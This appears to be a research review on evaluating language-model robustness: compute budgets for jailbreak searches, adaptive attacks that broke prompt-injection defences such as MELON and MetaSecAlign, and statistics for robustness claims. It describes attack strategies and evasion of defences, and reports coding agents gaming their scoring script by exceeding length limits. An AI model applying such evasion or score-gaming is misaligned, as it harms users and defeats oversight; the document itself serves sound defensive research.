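Pharmacologists face the same problem when they test drugs in combination. The review *Analysis of drug combinations* gives the example of two drugs with identical dose curves. A dose of 4 of either drug produces 25% of the full effect, and a dose of 8 produces 91%. If the drugs acted independently, taking 4 of each would produce about 44%. A trial that found 60% would therefore suggest synergy, even though the same total dose of either drug alone would have a larger effect.

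Red teams rarely compare a combined attack with a single search given the same total compute. Krishnan and colleagues ran JAMA, their joint attack on sound and text, for the same number of steps as the text-only attack, but did not match the compute. Wang and colleagues credit "interactive optimization" for why their alternating attack beat versions without the image or text search, but removing a search also removes an input that the attacker could change.

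Krishnan and colleagues expected their sequential attack, SAMA, to do worse than JAMA because it had fewer "degrees of freedom". But SAMA changes the same tokens and the same recording as JAMA, within the same limits. Comparing JAMA with pasted and sequential attacks therefore controls for what an attack can change, but the attacks must also have the same compute budget.

### Counting the compute

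Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure attacks in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. A forward pass, which runs a model with N parameters on L tokens, takes about 2NL FLOPs. A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about twice as many. For greedy coordinate gradient with 128 candidates, one step costs

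(128 + 3) × 2N·L_opt + 2N·L_gen + 2N_J·L_J

The first term covers evaluating the candidates and computing the gradient, where L_opt is the length of the request plus the string. The second covers writing a response of L_gen tokens, and the third covers a judge with N_J parameters reading L_J tokens. The total for a template attack, which disguises the request by inserting it into a randomly chosen ready-made template, includes only the last two terms. The total for a third attack, PAIR, also includes the computation used by a second language model to rewrite the request.

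The researchers ran these attacks on ten text models for up to ten steps, with ten random seeds. For each step limit, they recorded the risk, which is the share of trials that had succeeded by then, and the average compute spent per request. Plotting risk against compute gives a risk-compute curve. They summarize it by the compute needed to reach 50% risk, shown here in TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs) for one set of 200 harmful requests:

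| Model | Gradient search | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3, base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu3, after fine-tuning on examples | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu3, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

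On the final Tulu3, gradient search needed about 20 times as much compute as templates to reach 50%. Within ten steps, it succeeded on 54% of requests, compared with 90% for templates. Moving from the smallest Qwen2.5 to the 7-billion version multiplied the compute needed by 20 for gradient search but only by 2.8 for templates. Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B increased the compute needed for the other two attacks but made gradient search easier.

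Ten steps with 128 candidates test only 1,280 strings, compared with 256,000 in the original gradient search, so "not reached" means that a very short search failed. The absolute compute figures may also be unreliable. By the formula and typical lengths in the paper, one template attempt on an 8-billion-parameter model should take about 36 TFLOPs, mostly for the judge, but the table's first row lists 9.2. The ratios look more reliable. By the formula, a gradient step takes about 6.8 times as much compute as a template attempt, and the reported figures for the base model differ by a factor of 6.4.

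The other summary, average efficiency, is meant to measure how much risk an attacker gains per unit of compute. But the printed formula divides the area under the curve by the total compute, which gives the average risk over the budget. The published values are in risk per TFLOP and seem closer to the final success rate divided by the compute spent. On the final Tulu3, they are 0.0189 per TFLOP for templates and 0.0010 for gradient search.

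The full curve is more useful than either summary for comparing search schedules, because curves can cross. Under PAIR, Qwen3-4B was more robust than its safety-trained version at low compute and less robust at high compute. An alternating attack could similarly trail a sequential one early and overtake it later. The curve also shows when extra compute has stopped helping. For strings optimized on the smallest Qwen2.5 and tried on Qwen3-8B, success rose quickly and then levelled off at about 15%.

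### Other costs that a comparison can hide

FLOPs are hard to estimate for a closed model, so *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts calls to the target and separately tracks calls to the attacker's own model. With 5 target calls per request on Llama-3.1-8B, an attack that searches a tree of rewritten prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests and random variation on 43.5%. With 100 calls, the tree search succeeded on 91.5% and random variation on 96.0%. A red team can estimate FLOPs for a white-box joint attack, but it should also report calls if it later uses the attack on a closed model.

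*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the score that grows with the square of the number of steps. This lowers the scores of greedy coordinate gradient by 7.0 to 8.7 points and leaves a single-step attack unchanged. However, the size of the reduction depends on the chosen penalty, and a reader can't tell from the combined score how often the attack succeeded. Plotting success rate against the number of steps shows the two separately.

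A reported budget can also leave out earlier searches. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as using no budget. If a joint attack starts from the best string found by an earlier text attack, its budget has to include that earlier search.

An attack can also use extra compute to sample more responses to the same prompt. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) treats an attack as a choice between improving the prompt and drawing more responses from the model. One step of greedy coordinate gradient used as much compute as generating 92 responses of 256 tokens. At equal FLOPs, shifting compute from search to sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. Sampling 1,000 responses without any adversarial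 string broke Llama 3.1 8B on 65% of requests. A joint attack that draws more responses than its control can therefore succeed more often without finding a better pair.

### How many signal steps does one token step buy?

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested only text, but their cost model extends easily to signals. Leaving out responses and judging, a token step with 128 candidates costs about 131 forward passes. A signal step needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which together cost as much as three forward passes. At equal input length,

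131 / 3 ≈ 43.7

so an attacker can take 43 signal steps for the price of one token step. With the 32 candidates that JAMA uses, the number falls to 11, and with the original 512 it rises to 171.

The true number may be higher. The usual compute estimate for a backward pass assumes training, where half of the work goes into gradients for the model's weights. An attacker needs gradients only for the input, so a signal step may need closer to two forward passes' worth of compute. One token step would then use as much compute as about 65 signal steps.

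Long signals change the comparison more than this. Suppose the text takes up 100 tokens and the image or recording adds another 500. If both steps process all 600 tokens, the ratio is still 43. But a joint round, with one token step and one signal step, now costs

(131 + 3) × 600 = 80,400

units, where one unit is a forward pass over a single token. A text-only step costs 131 × 100 = 13,100 units. A joint attack with 1,000 rounds therefore uses as much compute as about 6,100 steps of the text-only attack, and a comparison at 1,000 steps each gives the text attack less than a sixth of the joint budget.

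A sequential attack that leaves the signal out of the token search uses only 13,100 units per token step. Each later signal step uses 1,800, so giving up one token step frees enough budget for only 7 signal steps.

Caching can reduce the computation that long signals require. If the signal comes before the text, the model can process it once, store the intermediate results and reuse them for every candidate string. The gradient computation takes 3 × 600 units and can fill the store, and the candidates add 128 × 100. The total is 14,600 units, which is less than a fifth of the total without caching and enough for 8 signal steps. If the text comes first, each new string changes what the model computes for the signal, so the saving mostly disappears. Each signal step also has to run the image or sound encoder again, while candidate strings can reuse the encoder's output.

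### Do cheap steps deserve more repetitions?

Alternating methods outside AI have used such ratios of computation to choose the number of steps per block. *Accelerated Multiplicative Updates and Hierarchical ALS Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Glineur, 2011) approximates a large table of numbers by the product of two smaller ones, updating each in turn. The first update of either small table requires a large calculation, which later updates of the same table can reuse. If the first update takes ρ times as much computation as a later one, the paper's rule is to make 1 + αρ updates before switching. An α of 1 worked best for one algorithm and 0.5 for another, and both converged faster than with a single update per turn.

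Fixing the number of updates based on how much computation they take also worked better than switching when progress slowed, although combining the two rules helped slightly on dense data. Gillis and Glineur warn against following the computation ratio too closely. On a collection of face images, the ratio gave well over a hundred updates of the smaller table, far more than were needed for that easy half of the problem.

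Spending equal compute on each block of an attack would mean about 43 signal steps per token step, which is a sensible setting to test but not necessarily the best one. In the table problem, each half is convex, so extra updates waste compute but can't lead that half to a poor local minimum. In the earlier trap with one token and one signal, however, six signal steps led to success and a seventh led to failure.

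*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of steps in both an image search and a prompt search. The image search altered a robot's camera image so that the robot would stop responding to instructions, while the prompt search replaced words in the instructions to keep the robot moving. The study tried 50 to 300 image steps and 5 to 30 prompt steps. More image steps helped up to about 200, and the gains from prompt steps flattened after 15 to 20, but using the maximum of both did not always give the best result. The study didn't hold compute constant, and the two searches had opposite goals, so the best step counts may not apply to a joint attack.

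The same study shows that equal step counts can be misleading. Its controls used the same 100 image steps with 20 fixed instructions. As printed, the opposed attack also runs ten rounds of word replacement on all 20 instructions before every image step. If checking a replacement takes one forward pass and finding the word to replace takes three, the opposed attack uses about 14 times as much compute. On one robot model, it raised success from 49.0% to 65.1%. Doing the opposing search and also asking a language model to write the instructions raised success to 73.3%, but the language model gave most of that gain without the search, reaching 70.1%.

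### The missing experiment

A controlled comparison would give every attack the same compute and keep the original image or recording present throughout, including during text-only attacks. Suppose each run has a budget of 134,000 forward passes, enough for 1,000 rounds of one token step and one signal step at a fixed input length. The budget would allow these updates:

| Attack | Token updates | Signal updates |
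|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Text only | 1,022 | 0 |
| Signal only | 0 | 44,666 |
| Separate, then pasted | 511 | 22,333 |
| Sequential, in each order | 511 | 22,333 |
| Alternating: 1 token step, 1 signal step | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alternating: 1 token step, 43 signal steps | 515 | 22,145 |
| Alternating: 10 token steps, 430 signal steps | 510 | 21,930 |
| Simultaneous | 1,022 | 1,022 |

The simultaneous attack gets slightly more rounds than one-to-one alternation because a single backward pass supplies both gradients. The attack-free condition would be scored twice, once with a single response per request and once with the whole budget used for extra responses.

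The pasted, sequential and two slower alternating attacks make almost the same number of updates to each input, so they differ mainly in coordination. If the pasted attack beats the better single-input attack, adding a second input helps more than searching longer on the first. If the sequential attack beats the pasted one, fitting one input to the other helps. If alternating beats sequential, returning to an input helps, and comparing the two slower alternating attacks shows how often to return. One-to-one alternation gives the signal far fewer steps, so a change in its success rate could come from how the steps are split rather than from coordination.

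Every attack should also have the same number of restarts, begin from the same set of strings and signals, and use the same limits. The red team should choose step sizes and lengths on separate requests and use equal compute to tune each attack, or it may pick settings that favour the joint attack. Recording the loss and the success rate on new requests throughout the run would give a curve for each schedule. If the signals are long, the budget has to count input length as well as passes. The toolbox *AdversariaLLM* (2025) already tracks queries, time and FLOPs and can evaluate an attack at every step, so this accounting needs no new methods.

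### Measuring interaction without being fooled by the scale

The experiment would measure the benefit of coordination directly, as the pasted attack's loss minus the joint attack's loss. Interaction is a different quantity, because it measures whether the effects of a finished string and signal add up. On the loss scale it is the Δ defined earlier, which is negative when the two reinforce each other. On the success scale, *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the corresponding formula for two treatments:

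I = p(both) − p(text) − p(signal) + p(neither)

where p is the success rate and a positive I means reinforcement. The same paper also defines interaction through ratios of rates and ratios of odds, where odds are p/(1 − p) and a value of 1 means no interaction.

These measures can disagree about the same attack. Suppose the success rate depends on the loss as p = 1/(1 + exp(2(L − 3))), and the string and the signal each lower the loss by 1.5, whether or not the other is present. Then Δ is exactly zero. These are the results for a harder and an easier model:

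| Starting loss | Neither | Text | Signal | Both | I | Ratio of rates | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 50.0% | +40.8 points | 0.55 | 1 |
| 4 | 11.9% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 98.2% | −36.1 points | 0.22 | 1 |

The inputs strongly reinforce each other on the harder model and strongly oppose each other on the easier one when we compare differences in success rate. When we compare ratios of success rates, they oppose each other on both models. The inputs show no interaction only on the loss and odds scales, and on the odds scale this is because of the curve chosen here. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, call interactions removable when they appear or disappear with the choice of scale, and list floors and ceilings among the causes.

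A ceiling on the success rate can also hide a real interaction. If the string and signal together lower the loss by an extra 0.5, success on the harder model rises from 50.0% to 73.1%. On the easier model, the same interaction raises it from 98.2% to 99.3%, a difference too small for most experiments to detect.

*A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (2026) reports an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests through images alone, 94% through text alone and 100% through both. Two independent attacks with the same individual rates would together succeed on 95.4%, so the combination did better than expected from independent attacks. I is nonetheless −18 points if no request succeeds without an attack, which suggests opposition. Adding images to text also cut the average number of queries from 2.42 to 1.90, so the images did help, but they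 could raise the success rate by at most 6 points.

Success rates also hide differences between attacks when every attack fails. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei et al., 2025) reports the attacker's loss in image attacks on models with different amounts of adversarial training. On the most robust model, an instruction to ignore text in the image raised the loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1. The chance of producing the target text was negligible either way, so success rates would have shown no difference. But the loss is only a proxy for harm, so a joint study should publish both the loss and the success rate for all four conditions.

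The experiment also needs enough requests. If success rates are near 50% and each condition uses a separate set of n requests, the standard error of I is about 1/√n. The 95% margin is then about 20 points either way with 100 requests per condition, and still about 9 points with 480. Using the same requests in all four conditions usually narrows the margin, because differences in how hard the requests are partly cancel out.

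## What happened to robustness claims when the search became stronger?

An equal-compute comparison can show which search schedule works better, but a robustness claim fails if any attacker in the stated class succeeds by any method. Since late 2025, several groups have searched harder for attacks on models and defences that had withstood earlier tests, and have usually found them.

Much of this work concerns prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. The search is much like the search for a jailbreak, but success usually means the model takes an action the attacker chose, such as sending a message.

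### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences in a study that appeared in October 2025 and then at USENIX Security 2026. Some defences add protective instructions to the prompt, and others train the model on known attacks, filter text with a second model, or run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

The attacks came from four families:

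- gradient search over tokens
- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacker model on which of its prompts worked
- evolutionary search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising prompts
- people

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they expected to work best. Most of the defences' original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on every test request. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

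The results below are for defences added to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack figures come from 80 simulated office and travel scenarios. The share of ordinary tasks completed comes from the full benchmark, which includes those scenarios as well as banking. The search could query the model up to 800 times per scenario, and the medians cover only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries |
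|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The fixed attack never broke MELON, but the search broke it on 89% of scenarios. PIGuard held up best, but the model completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked even with no defence, while the search succeeded on 75% of scenarios. With defences, the search succeeded on between 47% and 81%. The researchers believe a larger budget would break this model too, but they didn't test that.

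Knowing how a defence works also helped the attacker. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% when they did, because they could then write instructions that applied only to the original request.

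More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in the human contest, and they beat every challenge. On the 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. That comparison favours people, since many of them could try each scenario while the search had a single run. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues found that results varied a lot between runs of the search and expect restarts to help, so part of the human advantage may come from having many independent starting points.

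### How much can a gradient search over text show?

Nasr and colleagues tried the gradient attack on only one of the 12 defences, RPO, which adds an optimized instruction to the prompt. Greedy coordinate gradient broke it 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning 98%. They didn't use gradients on the other defences because they consider gradient methods unreliable for text. Small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably, and the search has to convert its result back into real tokens.

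In *Learning to Inject* (2026), greedy coordinate gradient raised the success rate of prompt injections on a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 11.2% to 23.0%. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning did far better. The paper attributes the weaker result to the objective, because the usual loss rewards an agreeable opening, while an injection has to produce a correctly formed action. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that optimization-based attacks also work less well on larger and newer models.

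Most white-box joint attacks on sound and images use the same kind of gradient search for the text part, so their failures are only limited evidence that a model is robust. A person or a language model that rewrites the request in ordinary words may still succeed.

### When agents redesign the search

*Claudini* (2026) suggests that earlier gradient attacks could have been stronger. It gave coding agents (language models that write and run programs) the code for more than 30 earlier token attacks and a script that scored new algorithms under a fixed compute budget. The agents wrote search algorithms rather than attack strings. An agent read the score after each test and then tried another version, testing about 100 in each main run.

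One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that checks whether a message breaks a given policy. An attack succeeds if the model classifies a harmful message as safe. The agents developed their algorithms on one request, and the algorithms were then tested on 40 others. I-GCG, MAC and TAO in the table are earlier attacks.

| Algorithm | Loss on the development request | Loss on the other requests | Success on the other requests |
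|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 47.5% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| Agent-designed, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent-designed, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

Ranking these algorithms by their loss on the development request would have almost reversed their order by success rate on new requests. TAO had the lowest loss and the lowest success rate.

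The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, the MetaSecAlign model that Nasr and colleagues also attacked. The agents never trained on it, and instead developed their algorithms by making three unrelated models produce random sequences of tokens. On 50 new tasks, the best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time after automated tuning, and the best agent-designed algorithms succeeded every time. *Learning to Inject* reports that ready-made templates almost never worked on the same model. These tests used different tasks, so their success rates aren't directly comparable, but an evaluator could have called this model nearly perfect or completely broken depending on the attack.

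Most of the agents' gains came from combining parts of known methods and tuning the settings. The best algorithm for random targets merged two variants of a continuous relaxation, and 46 of the later versions changed only its settings. The same agent did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. Its best loss was 2.12 when it started with greedy coordinate gradient alone, compared with 0.12 with the full library.

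The few new ideas were mostly ways to escape a local optimum. One version counted the steps since the last improvement and replaced some tokens at random when the count grew too high. A later one returned to the best state found so far before perturbing it. Another ran the search until it stopped improving, changed a few tokens, searched again briefly and kept the result if it was better. Feasibility pumps and the pixel attack by Zhong and Liu escape stalls in much the same way.

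It isn't clear how much these escapes contributed. The algorithm that reached 80% on the safeguard model used one, but the 75% algorithm was a hybrid of two earlier attacks. On random targets, the versions with random disturbances reached a loss of 0.37, worse than the merged relaxation's 0.12. Getting stuck was apparently only one of several things that limited these searches.

All of this search was over text. A joint attack can also stall at a partial minimum, and a way to escape is harder to design than in text-only search. If the attacker replaces a few tokens at random, the current signal may no longer suit the string, so a promising new string can look bad until the attacker adjusts the signal. *Claudini* doesn't show whether agents could solve that problem.

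The agents also exploited the scoring. Late in the first safeguard run, one lengthened the attack string beyond the limit, tried many random seeds and started each attempt from the previous best string. These changes greatly lowered the development loss but didn't help on new requests. *Claudini* still argues that any new defence should, at minimum, survive this kind of automated redesign.

### A small budget can flatter adversarial training

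Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, show that the attacker's search budget alone can change how effective a defence appears. They attacked retrievers, models that score how relevant a passage is to a search query. The attacker starts with an irrelevant passage and makes crude edits, such as swapping letters or duplicating words, until the passage ranks first. Success is easy to check from the ranking, without a judge.

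The search keeps a set of promising versions of the passage and tries several edits to each at every step. With the smaller budget it can test up to 8,192 versions, and with the larger one up to 131,072, or 16 times as many.

| Retriever | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial training on crude edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

An evaluator who stopped at the smaller budget could have reported that the model was robust, because adversarial training appears to cut the attack's success rate by 63 points at that budget. With the larger budget, the cut is only 22 points, and the attack still succeeds more than three-quarters of the time.

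The training had a considerable effect despite the shrinking gap. The attack's success rate against the ordinary retriever was already close to 100%, so it had almost no room to rise. The training reduced the odds of a successful attack about 25-fold at the smaller budget and 83-fold at the larger one. It also raised the average number of edits from 63 to 263, counting each failure as 512. The training made the attack take more work, but that doesn't support a claim that the model withstands it.

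The protection also didn't extend to a different search. When the attacker used gradients to choose token replacements, the trained retriever failed every time, after an average of 24 steps instead of 16. The retrievers are small models that don't write answers, so these exact figures wouldn't apply to a chatbot.

### Learning from failed attempts

An attacker can also use its budget to learn from the model's responses. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at ICML, tested three models as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. Each attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier responses. The defender started afresh each round, so the test resembles a series of new chats more than one long conversation.

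In the first round, the attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over 15 rounds, the rates reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively, and were still rising when the test ended. The conference abstract gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

More attempts normally give attackers more chances to succeed, so the researchers ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that history won none of 36, despite making 540 attempts in all. In those scenarios, learning from failures mattered far more than the number of tries.

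In another test, letting the defender also see the earlier rounds had the opposite effect, and the attack's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. The researchers then rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation, and the rate fell further, to 14.8%. An attack designed for a particular defence is therefore not necessarily stronger, and 31.5% is the better estimate of the risk to the defender with memory.

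Jain and colleagues also report that three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker alone. This is weak evidence that the attackers complement each other. No two contests produced exactly the same successful text, so the combined figure is the total number of wins from three times as many contests as the best attacker had alone.

### A stronger attacker against the same model

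Kurakin and colleagues, in experiments published by Google DeepMind in November 2026, vary the attacker while keeping the defended model the same. Their attack runs 16 agents in eight teams. The agents propose injections, see how the model responds, share notes and look up the best attempts so far. In each of 100 scenarios, they try to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. Because the action is harmless, the model can't use its knowledge of what is dangerous to resist the attack, so the experiments test whether it follows injected instructions at all.

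These are the success rates against two Gemini models, without the external filters that Google adds to its products:

| Attacker | Queries allowed | Against Gemini 3.7 Flash | Against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 150 | 21% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 18% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 69% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 94% | 34% |

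The three weaker attackers did not break Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario, so tests with them alone would have made it look fully robust. The strongest attacker broke it in 13 scenarios with 150 queries and in 34 with the full budget.

A limit on queries per scenario may also not account for what attackers learn from one scenario to the next. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker succeeded in 65% of scenarios when it started with an empty list of strategies and couldn't add to it. The rate rose to 95% when it could save each successful strategy for later scenarios. Both tests had a limit of 150 queries.

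### Does this happen with images too?

Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, report a similar result for models that take images and text. Their attacker is a language model that writes a description for an image generator and the text to accompany the resulting picture. They first revise the attacker's written strategy in response to failures, then freeze the strategy and train the attacker's weights to succeed more often. They call these updates alternating, but the schedule is sequential because the strategy and the weights are each updated in only one phase.

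Cui and colleagues report in their abstract that their attack succeeded on 81.0% of requests against GPT-4o, 78.9% against a preview of Gemini 3 Pro and 82.3% against Seed 2.0, as judged by a language model. These rates were up to 24.1 percentage points higher than those of the best earlier attack, which rewrote the image and text after each response but never changed its strategy or weights. The researchers trained their attacker on GPT-4o, so part of its advantage comes from search done before the test.

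Stronger search can evidently undermine robustness claims for images as well. But this method searches over the attacker's strategy and weights rather than small pixel changes, so it can't show which schedule works best for searching over tokens and a signal perturbation.

### Which defences held?

The defences that held up most clearly worked outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

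Nasr and colleagues left out another group of defences because these would block their attack in most of the scenarios by design. In these systems, the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so an injected instruction cannot add an action. In joint-search terms, the attacker's loss no longer depends on the text that the attacker controls, so no optimizer can lower it. However, such defences suit only some tasks, because many useful assistants have to decide what to do next from what they have just read.

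Neither approach extends easily to jailbreaks. A developer can check responses for a known password, but harmful advice has no fixed wording to look for. In a jailbreak, the attacker is also the user whose requests the model is supposed to follow.

Google's external defences also stopped most attacks in a small test. With them on, the swarm attack by Kurakin and colleagues broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, and an openly available attack broke it in 2. The swarm used a weaker attacker than Gemini 4 Argon and only 25 queries per scenario, so the test is limited evidence of robustness.

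### Is an unlimited attacker realistic?

Some developers of defences object that these tests assume too capable an attacker. *RAISED* (2026) claims robustness only against injections written without knowledge of the defended model, and treats adaptive attacks, which require an extra capability, as a separate question. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) instead calls an attacker trained on the defended model the more realistic threat.

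*RAISED* tried an adaptive attack using the reinforcement-learning method from *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026). Against most of the models and defences, no attempt earned a reward, so the attacker had nothing to learn from. The paper doesn't treat these failures as evidence of robustness. This caution seems right, because Yin and colleagues had met the same problem with standard reinforcement learning. A strong defence blocked nearly every early attempt, and the attacker stopped exploring before it found anything useful. When they changed the training to keep it exploring, they found that leading defences were still vulnerable.

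A more practical objection is that a company can stop an attacker before the search has finished. The security company Lakera recommends using session history to identify and block suspicious users early, so that they never get unlimited attempts. The results of Jain and colleagues give this some support, since almost no attack in their benchmark worked in the first round.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. They accept a defence that relies on computational difficulty, as encryption does, only if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence doesn't meet that standard if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

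Their own figures suggest that many attackers wouldn't need an unlimited budget. The median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, and someone could spread that many over several accounts. A query limit could still stop many of these searches, so a robustness claim that specifies the limit can be true and useful. It becomes misleading only when readers take it to cover attackers who can keep trying.

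Query limits protect less against joint attacks on tokens and signals, because most of these attacks need gradients and so run on a model whose weights the attacker already has. If the target is an open model, the attacker can search on a private copy for as long as they like, then submit the finished pair once. If the target is closed, they can search on a surrogate, and the main obstacle is getting the result to transfer. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful text attacks, they worked again 67.2% of the time on the same model but only 11.8% on a different one.

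## What must an evaluator show before a failed attack supports a robustness claim?

Stronger searches have overturned many robustness claims, so an evaluator whose attack fails has to show that it would probably have succeeded if the model had a flaw. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A mistake in the proof leaves the theorem unproved, whether or not anyone has shown the theorem to be false. Similarly, a serious fault in an evaluation is enough reason to doubt a defence, even if nobody has broken it yet.

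### Refutation, failed search and proof

One successful attack refutes the claim that no pair of string and signal within the limits breaks the model, however many other attempts failed. A failed search supports the claim only to the extent that the search would have found such a pair if one existed. A proof covers every pair in a stated set, including untried ones.

A reported success, which would refute the robustness claim, also needs checking because the judge may be wrong. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming program that reported many jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. By its estimate, phrase-matching judges catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless responses. If 5% of attempts really succeed, 1,000 attempts produce 45 true reports and 285 false ones, so only about one report in seven is real.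 One expert-confirmed success is therefore better evidence than many unchecked reports.

A single successful attack doesn't refute a claim that attacks seldom work. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a model that responds harmfully to 1% of prompts with one that does so for 0.5%. Over 520 prompts, we would expect about five harmful responses from the first model and three from the second, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate. The evaluator therefore has to say whether the claim is that no attack works or that attacks seldom work.

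### What are ten failures worth?

Suppose an evaluator gives even odds that a successful attack exists. If it does, each independent restart finds it with probability q. After n failures, Bayes' rule gives

P(an attack exists) = (1 − q)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − q)ⁿ)

| Chance that one restart finds an existing attack | Probability that one exists after 10 failures | Failures needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|
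| 0.1% | 49.7% | 2,943 |
| 5% | 37% | 58 |
| 30% | 2.7% | 9 |

Ten failures can be strong evidence of robustness or almost none, depending on q, the chance that one attempt finds an attack if one exists. The evaluator seldom knows q. Suppose it is equally likely to be 5% or 30%, and the prior probability that an attack exists is 50%. After ten failures, that probability falls to about 24%. If an attack does exist, the odds are about 21 to 1 that q is 5%, so the evaluator can learn more about the search than about the model.

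A search may be unable to find an attack that exists, for example because every restart begins with a token that leads into the trap described earlier. If there is a 20% chance that the search has such a flaw, no number of restarts can bring the probability that an attack exists below about 17%. To lower it further, the evaluator has to test the search itself.

The formula also assumes that restarts fail independently, but runs that share a starting string or a badly chosen loss tend to fail together. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, because each prompt in it depends on the responses to earlier ones. By the same reasoning, a 1,000-round run of a joint attack such as JAMA counts as one trial.

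For claims about acceptable risk, the evaluator also needs to know how often the attack succeeds against models that are safe enough. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models. If it also breaks 10% of safe enough models, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe enough by nine. If it breaks 85% of them, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Kaur points out that an attack success rate alone can't distinguish these two cases.

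### What do zero successes in 480 cases rule out?

Krishnan and colleagues used a test set of 480 requests in their study of sound and text. If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails on all 480 is (1 − p)⁴⁸⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.62%, so if the attack never succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 0.6%.

That limit applies to one attack on requests drawn in the same way. A different string and signal could still succeed on all 480. The limit also assumes the requests are independent. If they came in groups of ten similar requests, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would carry about as much information as 253 independent ones, and the limit would rise to about 1.2%.

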